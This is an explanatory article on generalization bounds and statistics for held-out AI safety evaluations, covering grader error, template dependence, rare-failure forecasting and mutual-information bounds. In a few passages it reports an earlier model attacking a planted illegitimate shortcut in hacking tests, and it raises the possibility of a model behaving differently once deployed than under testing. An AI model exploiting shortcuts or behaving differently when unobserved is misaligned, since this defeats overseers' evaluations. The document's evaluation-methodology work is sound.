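# Information-theoretic generalization bounds for held-out safety evaluations

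## What does a held-out safety score claim about deployment?

A held-out safety evaluation tests an AI model on prompts that played no part in building it. The developer runs the model on each prompt, a grader labels the responses, and the score is the share labelled as misbehaviour. Developers publish these scores in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a launch. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical evidence. Most readers of a system card care more about what the model will do after release than about the test prompts.

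Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when performance on a sample carries over to unseen cases. One of its tools is the generalization bound, a theorem that limits how far the rate on a sample can lie from the rate in the whole population the sample came from. Information-theoretic bounds express that limit using a quantity measured in bits, either how much information a model retains about particular prompts or how long a description of the model has to be. All of these theorems need assumptions about where the prompts came from, and most of the difficulty in applying them to safety comes from those assumptions.

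### Basic terms

A prompt is everything the model receives before it responds, whether that is one question or a long conversation with documents and tool results. The grader is the person or model that labels each response as misbehaviour or not. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible prompt. A model's failure rate on a distribution is the probability that the grader labels its response to a prompt drawn from that distribution as misbehaviour. In textbooks, this is the "risk" with a 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for any other response.

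The evaluation distribution, P_eval, is the source of the test prompts, and the deployment distribution, P_deploy, covers the prompts and contexts the model receives in use. P_deploy describes traffic that will exist, but P_eval is often hypothetical. When a team writes 1,000 prompts by hand, the prompts aren't sampled from anything, but the analyst treats them as draws from an imagined larger pool of prompts that the same team might have written.

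A held-out set is a set of evaluation prompts that the developer did not use to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Prompts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each comes from the same distribution and none carries information about the others. The generalization gap is the failure rate on the whole distribution minus the failure rate on the sample.

Three measures recur in the bounds. Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is infinite when the first gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the second. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

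Even a simple failure rate needs a stated unit. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Its model card reported that on four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

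### Zero failures in a thousand

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 held-out prompts, the grader finds no failures, and the developer wants to estimate how many of the model's next million conversations will go wrong. (For simplicity, count each conversation as one prompt and one response.) Zero would be a poor estimate, because a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 still has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent prompts, and it would fail in roughly 1,000 of the million conversations.

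Bad luck in the draw is only one way for the zero to mislead. Let R_eval and R_deploy be the model's failure rates on the two distributions, and let T_deploy be the share of deployed responses that really are misbehaviour, whatever label the grader would give them. Then

T_deploy − score = (T_deploy − R_deploy) + (R_deploy − R_eval) + (R_eval − score)

This equation holds simply because the middle terms cancel. It is still useful because each bracket has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

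The last bracket is the generalization gap, which contains two errors. The first is the error from reuse or leakage. It is the average gap over many repetitions of the whole procedure of drawing prompts, building and selecting a model, and scoring it. This average is zero if the prompts had no influence on the model. The second is sampling error, the difference between the gap in a single run and that average.

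| Error | How it could hide failures behind the zero | Bounds that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The 1,000 prompts happened to miss the ones on which the model fails | Split-sample bounds |
| Reuse or leakage | The prompts got into the training data, or the developer kept adjusting the model until it passed them | Mutual-information, PAC-Bayes and rate-distortion bounds |
| Distribution difference | Users send prompts of a kind that the test seldom or never contains | Bounds that charge for the distance between P_eval and P_deploy |
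| Grader error | The model misbehaved and the grader missed it | None |

Split-sample bounds are ordinary confidence bounds on data kept apart from training. Mutual-information bounds limit the average generalization gap based on how much the finished model depends on the prompts it has seen. A PAC-Bayes bound gets looser as the model gets further from a prior, a starting guess about the model fixed before anyone looked at the data. Rate-distortion bounds depend on how many bits are needed to describe the model when small errors are allowed. The division in the table is a little too neat, since PAC-Bayes bounds and many compression bounds limit the whole generalization gap, including the part due to chance.

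The score can also err in either direction. Developers often pick test prompts because earlier models failed on them, which pushes the score above the deployed rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its hardest benchmarks are "not representative of average production traffic." But a hard test can also understate the deployed rate, because a model can pass every deliberate attack in the test and still give bad answers to ordinary questions the test left out.

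Kaur divides the problem differently, into three conditions that an evaluation must meet. It must have enough prompts to separate signal from noise, the prompts must represent deployment, and passing must reflect a real property of the model rather than familiarity with the particular test items. The first condition corresponds to sampling error and the second to distribution difference. The third involves both reuse and distribution difference, because a model that has merely learned the style of a test will do badly both on fresh wording and with real users. Kaur has no separate condition for the grader and treats the scoring rule as part of the definition of the harm rate, so a stricter judge produces a higher rate for the same model.

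### Grader error

The bounds follow the same convention. They limit the rate at which the grader flags responses and take each label as given. How far that rate can stray from the truth depends on two properties of the grader. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set them out for the now common case in which a language model does the grading. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the judge flags a response that really is bad, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a good one. The two rates are related by

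judged failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

An error analysis in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) shows how grader errors can distort a score. Human annotators made 5,000 decisions, each on one record and one category of harm, and marked 146 responses (2.9%) as harmful. The automated grader agreed with the humans about 94% of the time on whether a response was harmful, but it missed 76 of the 146 harmful responses and raised 233 false alarms. As a result, it put the overall rate at 6.1%, about double the human figure. When failures are rare, false alarms dominate the total because there are so many harmless responses to mislabel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains more generally that wrongly rejecting good responses lowers the score when the model is mostly right, while wrongly accepting bad ones raises it when the model is mostly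 wrong.

A score of zero raises a different concern, that the grader misses failures. In the extreme case, a grader that never flags anything gives every model a perfect score. A grader with the false positive rate just described, about 4.8%, would have raised about 48 false alarms on 1,000 harmless responses, so one that raised none is probably not prone to false alarms. But it may still miss failures. From the formula, the true failure rate is at most the judged rate divided by the TPR. If the grader catches 48% of failures, any upper limit on the graded failure rate must therefore be multiplied by about 2.1 to give an upper limit on the true rate.

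Feng and colleagues propose adjusting the pass mark to account for the judge's errors. People label a small set of responses, which the developer uses to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR. The developer then adjusts the pass mark on the large machine-graded set to match, adding a margin for the uncertainty in those estimates. This seems sensible, but it assumes that both sets are i.i.d. samples, so that the judge errs at the same rates on each. Those rates may not hold across different kinds of content. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated domains such as finance, and better at spotting explicit material such as violence. A TPR measured on requests about violence would then overstate the judge's TPR for a product that mostly gives financial advice.

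Agreement between judges can also be low. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested a patch meant to restore safe behaviour in fine-tuned models, using three language models as judges. The judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of the 275,966 judged items. Han and Takahashi used the majority vote, and found that relying on a single judge could turn a measured safety gain into a loss on the same responses.

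In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI use the same grader before and after release, which makes the forecast and the outcome comparable. They state that their rates are outputs of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect. If the grader cannot detect a kind of misbehaviour, both rates will omit it, and they may still agree perfectly.

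### Two separate i.i.d. assumptions

Discussions of generalization often conflate the assumption that training and test prompts come from the same distribution with the assumption that test and deployment prompts do.

The match between training and test mainly concerns capability. A model trained on prompts of a certain kind tends to do well on more of the same kind, so this match helps to make the score good. Safety depends on the match between test and deployment, which makes the score informative whether it is good or bad. As long as the test prompts had no influence on the model, a split-sample bound needs only this second match, because its proof doesn't use the training data. If a developer trained a chatbot only on chess problems and then tested it on 1,000 random draws from its future traffic, the score would probably be terrible, but it would still be a valid estimate of the deployed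 failure rate.

Without the second match, the score puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur supposes that the model fails on exactly the prompts in some region that has almost no probability under P_eval and almost all of it under P_deploy. The model can then show no failures on the test and still fail nearly every user. Nobody expects a real deployment to look like that, but the 1,000 clean results do not rule it out. Ruling it out requires a further assumption linking the two distributions.

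Strictly speaking, the second match never holds before release, if only because testing happens before deployment. A model that can infer the date from its context could in principle behave differently once deployed. The developer can address this by grading a random sample of deployed conversations. Checked and unchecked conversations then come from the same distribution, whatever the users are doing, as long as the model cannot predict which ones the developer will check. However, this evidence arrives only after launch, and it concerns the average rate, which is little assurance if a single failure would be catastrophic.

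Williams and colleagues try to get closer to P_deploy before launch. They object that ordinary evaluations draw on "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", such as handcrafted scenarios and adversarial examples. Instead, they take real conversations with a previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They further divide the distribution difference into two parts. One comes from the conversations, since people may use the new model differently. The other comes from the surroundings, for instance when a simulated tool returns something different from what it would return in the live product.

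### What "held-out" means in practice

The word "held-out" describes only how the prompts relate to the model, not how they relate to deployment. The study by Han and Takahashi is a clear example. Their patch adjusts a model's weights along a direction estimated from an aligned model's internal representations of a set of prompts. They took 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total, shuffled each one, and used about 60% of the prompts to estimate the direction and the other 40% or so for scoring, with no prompt in both sets. Because both sets come from the same shuffled pools, they match almost by design, but the split makes it no more certain that the test prompts match deployment. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their results measure "within-suite generalization", not transfer to a different distribution of prompts.

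OpenAI uses "held-out" to mean something more demanding than a random split. In its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had generated none of the training data. Several of the alignment tests did not exist until training was over. Both choices deliberately make the test data differ from the training data, to see whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar material. This gives better evidence than a random split can, though P_eval is still a distribution that OpenAI designed.

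In one of those tests, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted an illegitimate shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI writes that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult challenges. In a broader simulation built from 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or about 630 times per million tasks. At that rate, a test on 1,000 independent tasks would produce no flags slightly more than half the time.

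## How much can a fresh held-out set prove?

A held-out score is easiest to interpret when the developer uses each prompt only once, after the model is final, and when deployed conversations come from the same distribution as the test prompts. R_eval and R_deploy are then the same number, R, and the score differs from R only because of sampling error. Real evaluations often break both conditions, but this best case shows the most a test of a given size could prove. As before, a failure is a response that the grader flags.

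Under these conditions, each graded response is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability R. The developer sees k failures in n responses and wants an upper limit on R. A confidence bound gives a limit that falls below R with probability at most δ, which the developer chooses in advance. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

### Hoeffding's bound

The best-known bound of this kind comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives it from the probability of a misleadingly low score. Let K be the number of failures in a fresh set of n prompts. For any positive number λ, K is at most k exactly when e^(−λK) is at least e^(−λk). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some threshold is at most its average divided by that threshold.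 Therefore

P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) × E[e^(−λK)] = e^(λk) × (1 − R + R e^(−λ))^n

The equality needs independence, which makes the average of a product over n prompts equal to the product of n averages. When k/n is below R, the best choice of λ turns the right-hand side into e^(−n × KL), where KL is the KL divergence between a coin with failure probability k/n and one with failure probability R. That divergence is at least 2(R − k/n)². The probability that the score falls short of R by ε or more is therefore at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives Hoeffding's bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

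R ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 prompts and no failures, the square root is 0.0387, so the developer can conclude that the failure rate is at most 3.9%. That still allows about 39,000 failures in a million conversations.

This limit is much looser than it needs to be. With no failures (k = 0), all of the looseness comes from the squared term. The KL divergence is then −ln(1 − R), which is close to R for small R, but the proof replaces it with 2R². At a failure rate of 0.3%, this replaces 0.003 with 0.000018. Hoeffding's bound in effect treats every failure rate as if it were near one half, where scores vary the most from sample to sample, so it is less loose in that range. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 cases, it gives a 90% interval of 0.26 to 0.50, and the exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47.

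### The exact bound and the rule of three

The exact calculation, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. The upper limit is the largest R at which k or fewer failures would still have probability at least δ:

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) R^j (1 − R)^(n−j) ≥ δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n prompts fail. If the true rate were above this limit, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one would have been below δ.

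For a clean result, the sum has only one term, (1 − R)^n, so the limit is 1 − δ^(1/n). With 1,000 prompts at 95% confidence, this is 0.299%. Since ln(1/0.05) is almost 3, the limit at this confidence level is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it when a side effect never appears in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this use as a regulatory requirement.

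| Prompts, all passed | Exact 95% limit | Hoeffding 95% limit | Failures per million at the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 12.2% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 3.87% | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 1.22% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.39% | 30 |

A clean run on 1,000 prompts is compatible with up to about 3,000 failures in the next million conversations, a limit of 0.3%. Getting the same limit from Hoeffding's bound would take about 166,000 clean prompts. The exact limit rises fairly slowly with observed failures, to 0.47% for one failure in 1,000 prompts and 1.05% for five.

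The 95% is how often the method works over many evaluations, not how likely this particular model is to be under the limit. The limit falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, so a developer who reports many such limits should expect some of them to be wrong. Suppose the developer tests 20 kinds of harm with 1,000 prompts each and wants all 20 limits to hold together with 95% confidence. Dividing δ by 20 is a safe way to do this, and it raises each clean limit from 0.3% to 0.6%. Splitting a single test into subgroups raises the limits even more. If the 1,000 prompts cover ten languages equally, each language has only 100 prompts and a limit of about 3%.

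The usual error bars fail badly when an evaluation finds no failures. The standard error of a pass/fail score s is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero when s is zero, so the interval has no width. Langford objects that an interval should never have zero width when the sample is finite. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues more broadly that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but gives inadequate estimates of uncertainty for small, specialised ones. For rare failures, even thousands of prompts may not be enough, because the approximation's accuracy depends on how many failures the developer sees.

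### Why the size of the model does not matter

The limit depends only on n, k and δ, so 1,000 clean prompts support the same claim about a small spam filter as about a model with a trillion parameters. Langford states the theorem for every classifier and every distribution, because the model affects the failure count only through R. Applying it therefore doesn't require knowing how the model works internally. The limit also holds for a model that answers at random, as long as each independent prompt contributes one response.

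For the bound to hold, the developer must settle on the model first. Langford describes this as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier before a verifier draws the test examples.

No theorem can get an upper limit on the failure rate below 0.299% from the same clean result. A model with a failure rate just under 0.299% has a slightly better than 5% chance of passing all 1,000 prompts, so any method that gave a lower figure after a clean run would be wrong about some such model more than 5% of the time. To prove a tighter limit, the developer needs more prompts, more information from each prompt, or further assumptions about the model.

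### Prompts that share a template

Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in this framework. It is often doubtful in safety tests because writing 1,000 unrelated prompts is hard. A team may instead write 100 templates and fill in each one ten ways, changing the name of a chemical or the job of the supposed user. If the model's result depended entirely on the template, the 1,000 prompts would provide no more information than 100, and the exact limit after a run with no failures would be 2.95% instead of 0.299%.

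Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for such groups, or clusters. With s_i for the result on prompt i and s̄ for the overall score, it is

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts from the same cluster. Suppose the model fails on ten of the 1,000 prompts, for a failure rate of 1% and an ordinary standard error of about 0.31 percentage points. If all ten failures come from one template, the pairs within that template raise the clustered standard error to about 1 point, the same as for one failure in 100 prompts. If the ten failures fall on ten different templates, the clustered standard error is almost the same as the ordinary one. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but added only 10% on RACE-H,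 another reading test.

After a clean run, however, every term in this formula is zero, so the developer cannot use it to estimate how much the templates matter. The estimate must come from elsewhere, usually as an intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that lies between templates rather than within them. With m prompts per template, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and dividing n by it gives an effective number of prompts. The table applies this to 100 templates with ten variants each.

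| ρ | Effective number of prompts | Approximate 95% limit after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 0.74 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% |

The value 0.74 comes from Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each school mathematics question, and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, and on the ten-template sets it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Widening the interval with a value of ρ estimated on other questions raised that figure to between 93% and 98% on sets drawn from few templates.

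*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, shows a more extreme case. Each of its rules generates an average of about 45 questions, and ρ is about 0.9. The effective sample is therefore only about 130 questions, which raises the margin of error from an apparent 1.2 points to 7.5. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also finds dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. But the effect is not always large. Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.03 between the code repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

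These are all tests of capability, and ρ for rare safety failures could be quite different. The effective number is also only approximate. Kaur points out that the exact binomial bound needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each template its own failure rate. With ρ at 0.74, that model gives a limit of about 1.6% for the same 100 templates, compared with 2.3% in the table. Both limits are more than five times what a developer would report by treating the prompts as independent.

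### How far a clean result should shift belief

A confidence limit does not tell a regulator how much to change their mind. Kaur addresses this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at some worrying rate p. Under the other, it fails at an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of p. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the worrying rate by the likelihood ratio

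[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the most that one result can shift these odds within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a result with no failures, and regrading or aggregating the results cannot strengthen that evidence.

At a worrying rate of 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by about 0.995, so halving them takes 138 prompts and cutting them by a factor of ten takes 458. Kaur also gives a standard that uses only the worrying rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should have less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt, which requires 299 prompts. All three prompt counts are correct, and AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for each if its prompts count as independent.

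The number of prompts required is inversely proportional to the failure rate. The 1,000 clean prompts in the running example are strong evidence against a 1% rate, because they cut its odds by a factor of more than 150. For a rate of one in 1,000, they multiply the odds by only 0.61, so someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would still give the worrying hypothesis a 38% chance. For a rate of one in 10,000, that chance would fall only to 49%.

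With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds that the model is unsafe only if the worrying rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The strength of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds must fall by a factor of 100 to justify release. That takes a clean result on 915 prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, or on 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

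Kaur claims that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. One failure in n prompts multiplies the odds that the model's failure rate is p rather than p/2 by 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^(n − 1). The factor of two comes from the failure and counts against the model, while the n − 1 passes count in its favour. The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.07% for 1,000. Below that rate, a single failure is stronger evidence than no failures.

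When p is between 0.69/n and 1.39/n, a fairly narrow range, a single failure counts against the model but carries less weight than a run with no failures. Above 1.39/n, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, because the worrying rate predicts more failures than that. In Kaur's example, a 1% rate over 520 prompts predicts about five failures, so seeing only one favours the safer hypothesis, and seeing none is 1.4 times as strong evidence for it.

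These results assume roughly independent prompts, a fixed grader and only two possible failure rates, p and half of p. If the lower rate were zero, it would take 69 clean prompts instead of 138 to halve the odds that the model has a 1% failure rate, and a single failure would rule out the zero rate. Comparing p with half of p is reasonable for testing a claimed 50% improvement, but it makes less sense when the question is whether a catastrophic behaviour exists at all.

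Kaur's limit also applies to ordinary prompts, which barely distinguish the two hypotheses. Skilled attackers may distinguish them much better. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a worrying rate of one in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the campaign's success rate on models known to be unsafe. The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attacker sends, because each attempt builds on the last.

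### Forecasting failures that the test never shows

A pass/fail label doesn't show how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a request almost every time may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the behaviour. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger deployment.

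The method estimates the elicitation probability q of every test prompt and converts it to a score, −log(−log q). It then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. A straight line through those ten points, extended to rarer prompts, gives the forecast. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that the distribution of the largest of many independent draws tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the plot is close to a straight line in the tail.

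A made-up example shows how much the line can add. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the prompts are ten times as rare. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each factor of ten, it reaches about −1.2 for the most dangerous prompt in a million. That is an elicitation probability of 6.5%, or about one in 15, even though no prompt in the test exceeded one in 10,000. But the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 prompts cover only one factor of ten in rarity, and the forecast extrapolates across three more.

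Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the elicitation probabilities. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time.

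Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would work more than half the time. These results are encouraging, but no simulated deployment was more than about three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the same line could extend to billions of prompts, but they didn't test it at that scale.

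*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions the forecast needs besides matching distributions. The tail must stay nearly straight out to the size of the deployment, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that turn out to be most dangerous. If a dangerous kind makes up one in 100,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the other kinds. A deployment of a million would contain about ten. The forecast can therefore be far too low even when both sets are i.i.d. samples from the same distribution.

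Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction on real prompts. They took messages marked toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its tail becomes easier to extrapolate. One version of this training, designed to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared forecast error on these prompts by a factor of 3.2 for one small model. They warn that training against a risk score can make that score a worse measure of safety.

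*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also tests extreme-value forecasting, but its test is easier than it looks. It randomly splits 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, into an evaluation set and a simulated deployment set. Nearly every request in the deployment set therefore has a paraphrase in the evaluation set. The test shows that the forecast can work for new wordings, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of requests.

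### Oversampling risky prompts

A developer can also look for rare failures where they are most likely. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. In fact, the simulation would miss it about 90% of the time. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, a method known as importance sampling. If the developer draws prompts from a distribution Q instead of P_deploy, the estimated failure rate is

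(1/n) × Σ [P_deploy(x_i) / Q(x_i)] × f(x_i)

where f(x_i) is 1 if the model fails on prompt x_i and 0 otherwise. A prompt that is 50 times as common in the test as in deployment counts for one fiftieth as much. The estimate is correct on average as long as the weights are right and Q gives some probability to every prompt on which the model could fail in deployment.

Oversampling risky prompts works well when failures are concentrated among prompts that the developer can recognise, but it helps less when the model passes every test. Suppose 1% of deployment prompts are risky, and the developer splits 1,000 test prompts evenly between risky and ordinary ones. If the model passes them all, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6% for each group. Risky prompts would then contribute at most 60 failures per million conversations, but ordinary prompts, which make up the other 99% of traffic,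 could contribute up to about 5,900. The overall limit is therefore about twice as high as if the developer had sampled all 1,000 prompts at random. Oversampling lowers the limit only if the developer has some other reason to believe that ordinary prompts are safe.

The weights are another difficulty, because nobody can write down the probability of every possible prompt in deployment. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) avoids this by estimating failure probabilities under an explicit reference distribution over prompts. These probabilities are well defined, whereas an adversarial search finds failures without showing how common they are. The estimates apply to deployment only to the extent that the reference distribution resembles real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes combining methods by using precise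 estimates of individual elicitation probabilities as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

Importance sampling doesn't require a straight tail, because the developer observes the failures instead of extrapolating to them. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures could do harm, even during a test. The method also depends on old prompts being a good guide to future ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting earlier conversations will not reveal risks from a new model's abilities if those conversations do not bring them out. Extreme-value forecasts have the same weakness. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of prompts, not their kind, and note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and users may put a more capable model to new uses.

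## How does mutual information bound the gap between seen and unseen prompts?

Split-sample bounds hold only for prompts that had no influence on the model. A model's score on its training prompts is usually too high, because training pushed it towards good answers on those prompts. In the extreme case, the model could memorise a safe reply to each one and misbehave on everything else. Mutual-information bounds limit how far performance on training data can overstate performance on new data from the same source. They apply equally to test prompts that leaked into training.

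A model can do systematically better on its training prompts than on similar new ones only if it depends on which prompts it was trained on. If it contains little information about those prompts, the average performance gap must be small.

### The Xu-Raginsky bound

The standard result comes from Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. They extended earlier work by Russo and Zou, which covered only finite sets of possible models. Let S be a training set of n i.i.d. prompts, and let W be the model that a learning algorithm produces from S. The algorithm may involve randomness. Write L_S(W) for the model's average loss on the training set and L(W) for its average loss on the whole distribution. Then

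|E[L(W) − L_S(W)]| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n)

The left-hand side is the size of the generalization gap, averaged over the choice of training set and any randomness in training. I(S;W) is the mutual information between the training set and the model in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The number σ describes how widely the loss spreads. Formally, the loss ℓ(w, Z) of a fixed model w on a random prompt Z must be σ-sub-Gaussian, which means that for every real number λ

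log E[e^(λ(ℓ(w,Z) − E[ℓ(w,Z)]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

The bound requires, roughly, that extreme losses be no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any loss between a and b meets this requirement with σ = (b − a)/2. For a 0-1 loss, σ is 1/2 and the bound becomes √(I(S;W)/(2n)). This has the same form as Hoeffding's bound, with I(S;W) in place of ln(1/δ), but it limits the average gap and has no confidence level.

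The proof compares the real situation, where the developer trains W on S, with an imaginary one, where W comes from the same algorithm but S is a fresh set independent of W. Let g = L(W) − L_S(W). In the imaginary situation, g averages zero because a fresh set is an unbiased sample for any model. The proof then bounds how far the dependence between S and W can move that average.

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality answers this. For any distributions P and Q and any function F (as long as the averages exist),

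E_P[F] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^F]

So F can have a much larger average under P than under Q only if the two distributions are far apart, or if F is occasionally very large under Q. Let P be the real joint distribution of S and W, and let Q be the imaginary one. The KL divergence between them is I(S;W), by the definition of mutual information. Setting F = λg, for a positive number λ, gives

λ E[g] ≤ I(S;W) + log E_Q[e^(λg)]

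The second step uses the sub-Gaussian assumption. For any fixed model, g is an average of n independent deviations, so the last term is at most λ²σ²/2n. Dividing by λ gives

E[g] ≤ I(S;W)/λ + λσ²/2n

The best choice, λ = √(2n I(S;W))/σ, makes the two terms equal, and their sum is the bound. Negative values of λ give the same limit in the other direction. (Xu and Raginsky apply the inequality to the training loss. Applying it to the gap itself is slightly more direct.)

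For example, a safety filter might give each prompt a harm score between 0 and 1 and block every prompt that scores at or above a cutoff. The developer collects 1,000 harmful prompts and sets the cutoff at their lowest score, rounded down to one of 1,024 levels, so the filter blocks all 1,000. A failure is a harmful prompt that gets through, and W is the cutoff. Ten bits can encode the cutoff, so its mutual information with the training prompts is at most 6.9 nats. The bound is √(6.9/2,000), or 5.9%. If the developer repeated this procedure many times, the filters would on average let through at most 5.9% of new harmful prompts from the same source.

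For a 0-1 loss, the bound is below 100% only if the model holds less than 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information per training prompt. A model that can recite its training prompts holds far more than that.

### Why the bound can be infinite

Now suppose the developer doesn't round the cutoff and scores are real numbers with endless digits. The cutoff then exactly equals one training score, and it contains infinitely many bits of information about the training set. More generally, when a deterministic algorithm produces W from S, I(S;W) equals the entropy of W, which is infinite if W varies continuously.

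A new harmful prompt gets past the filter only if it scores below all 1,000 training prompts. Each of the 1,001 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the expected failure rate is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, well below the bound of 5.9%. Storing the cutoff as a 64-bit number would raise the bound to about 15%, and adding more bits would raise it without limit, though the extra bits barely affect which prompts the filter blocks.

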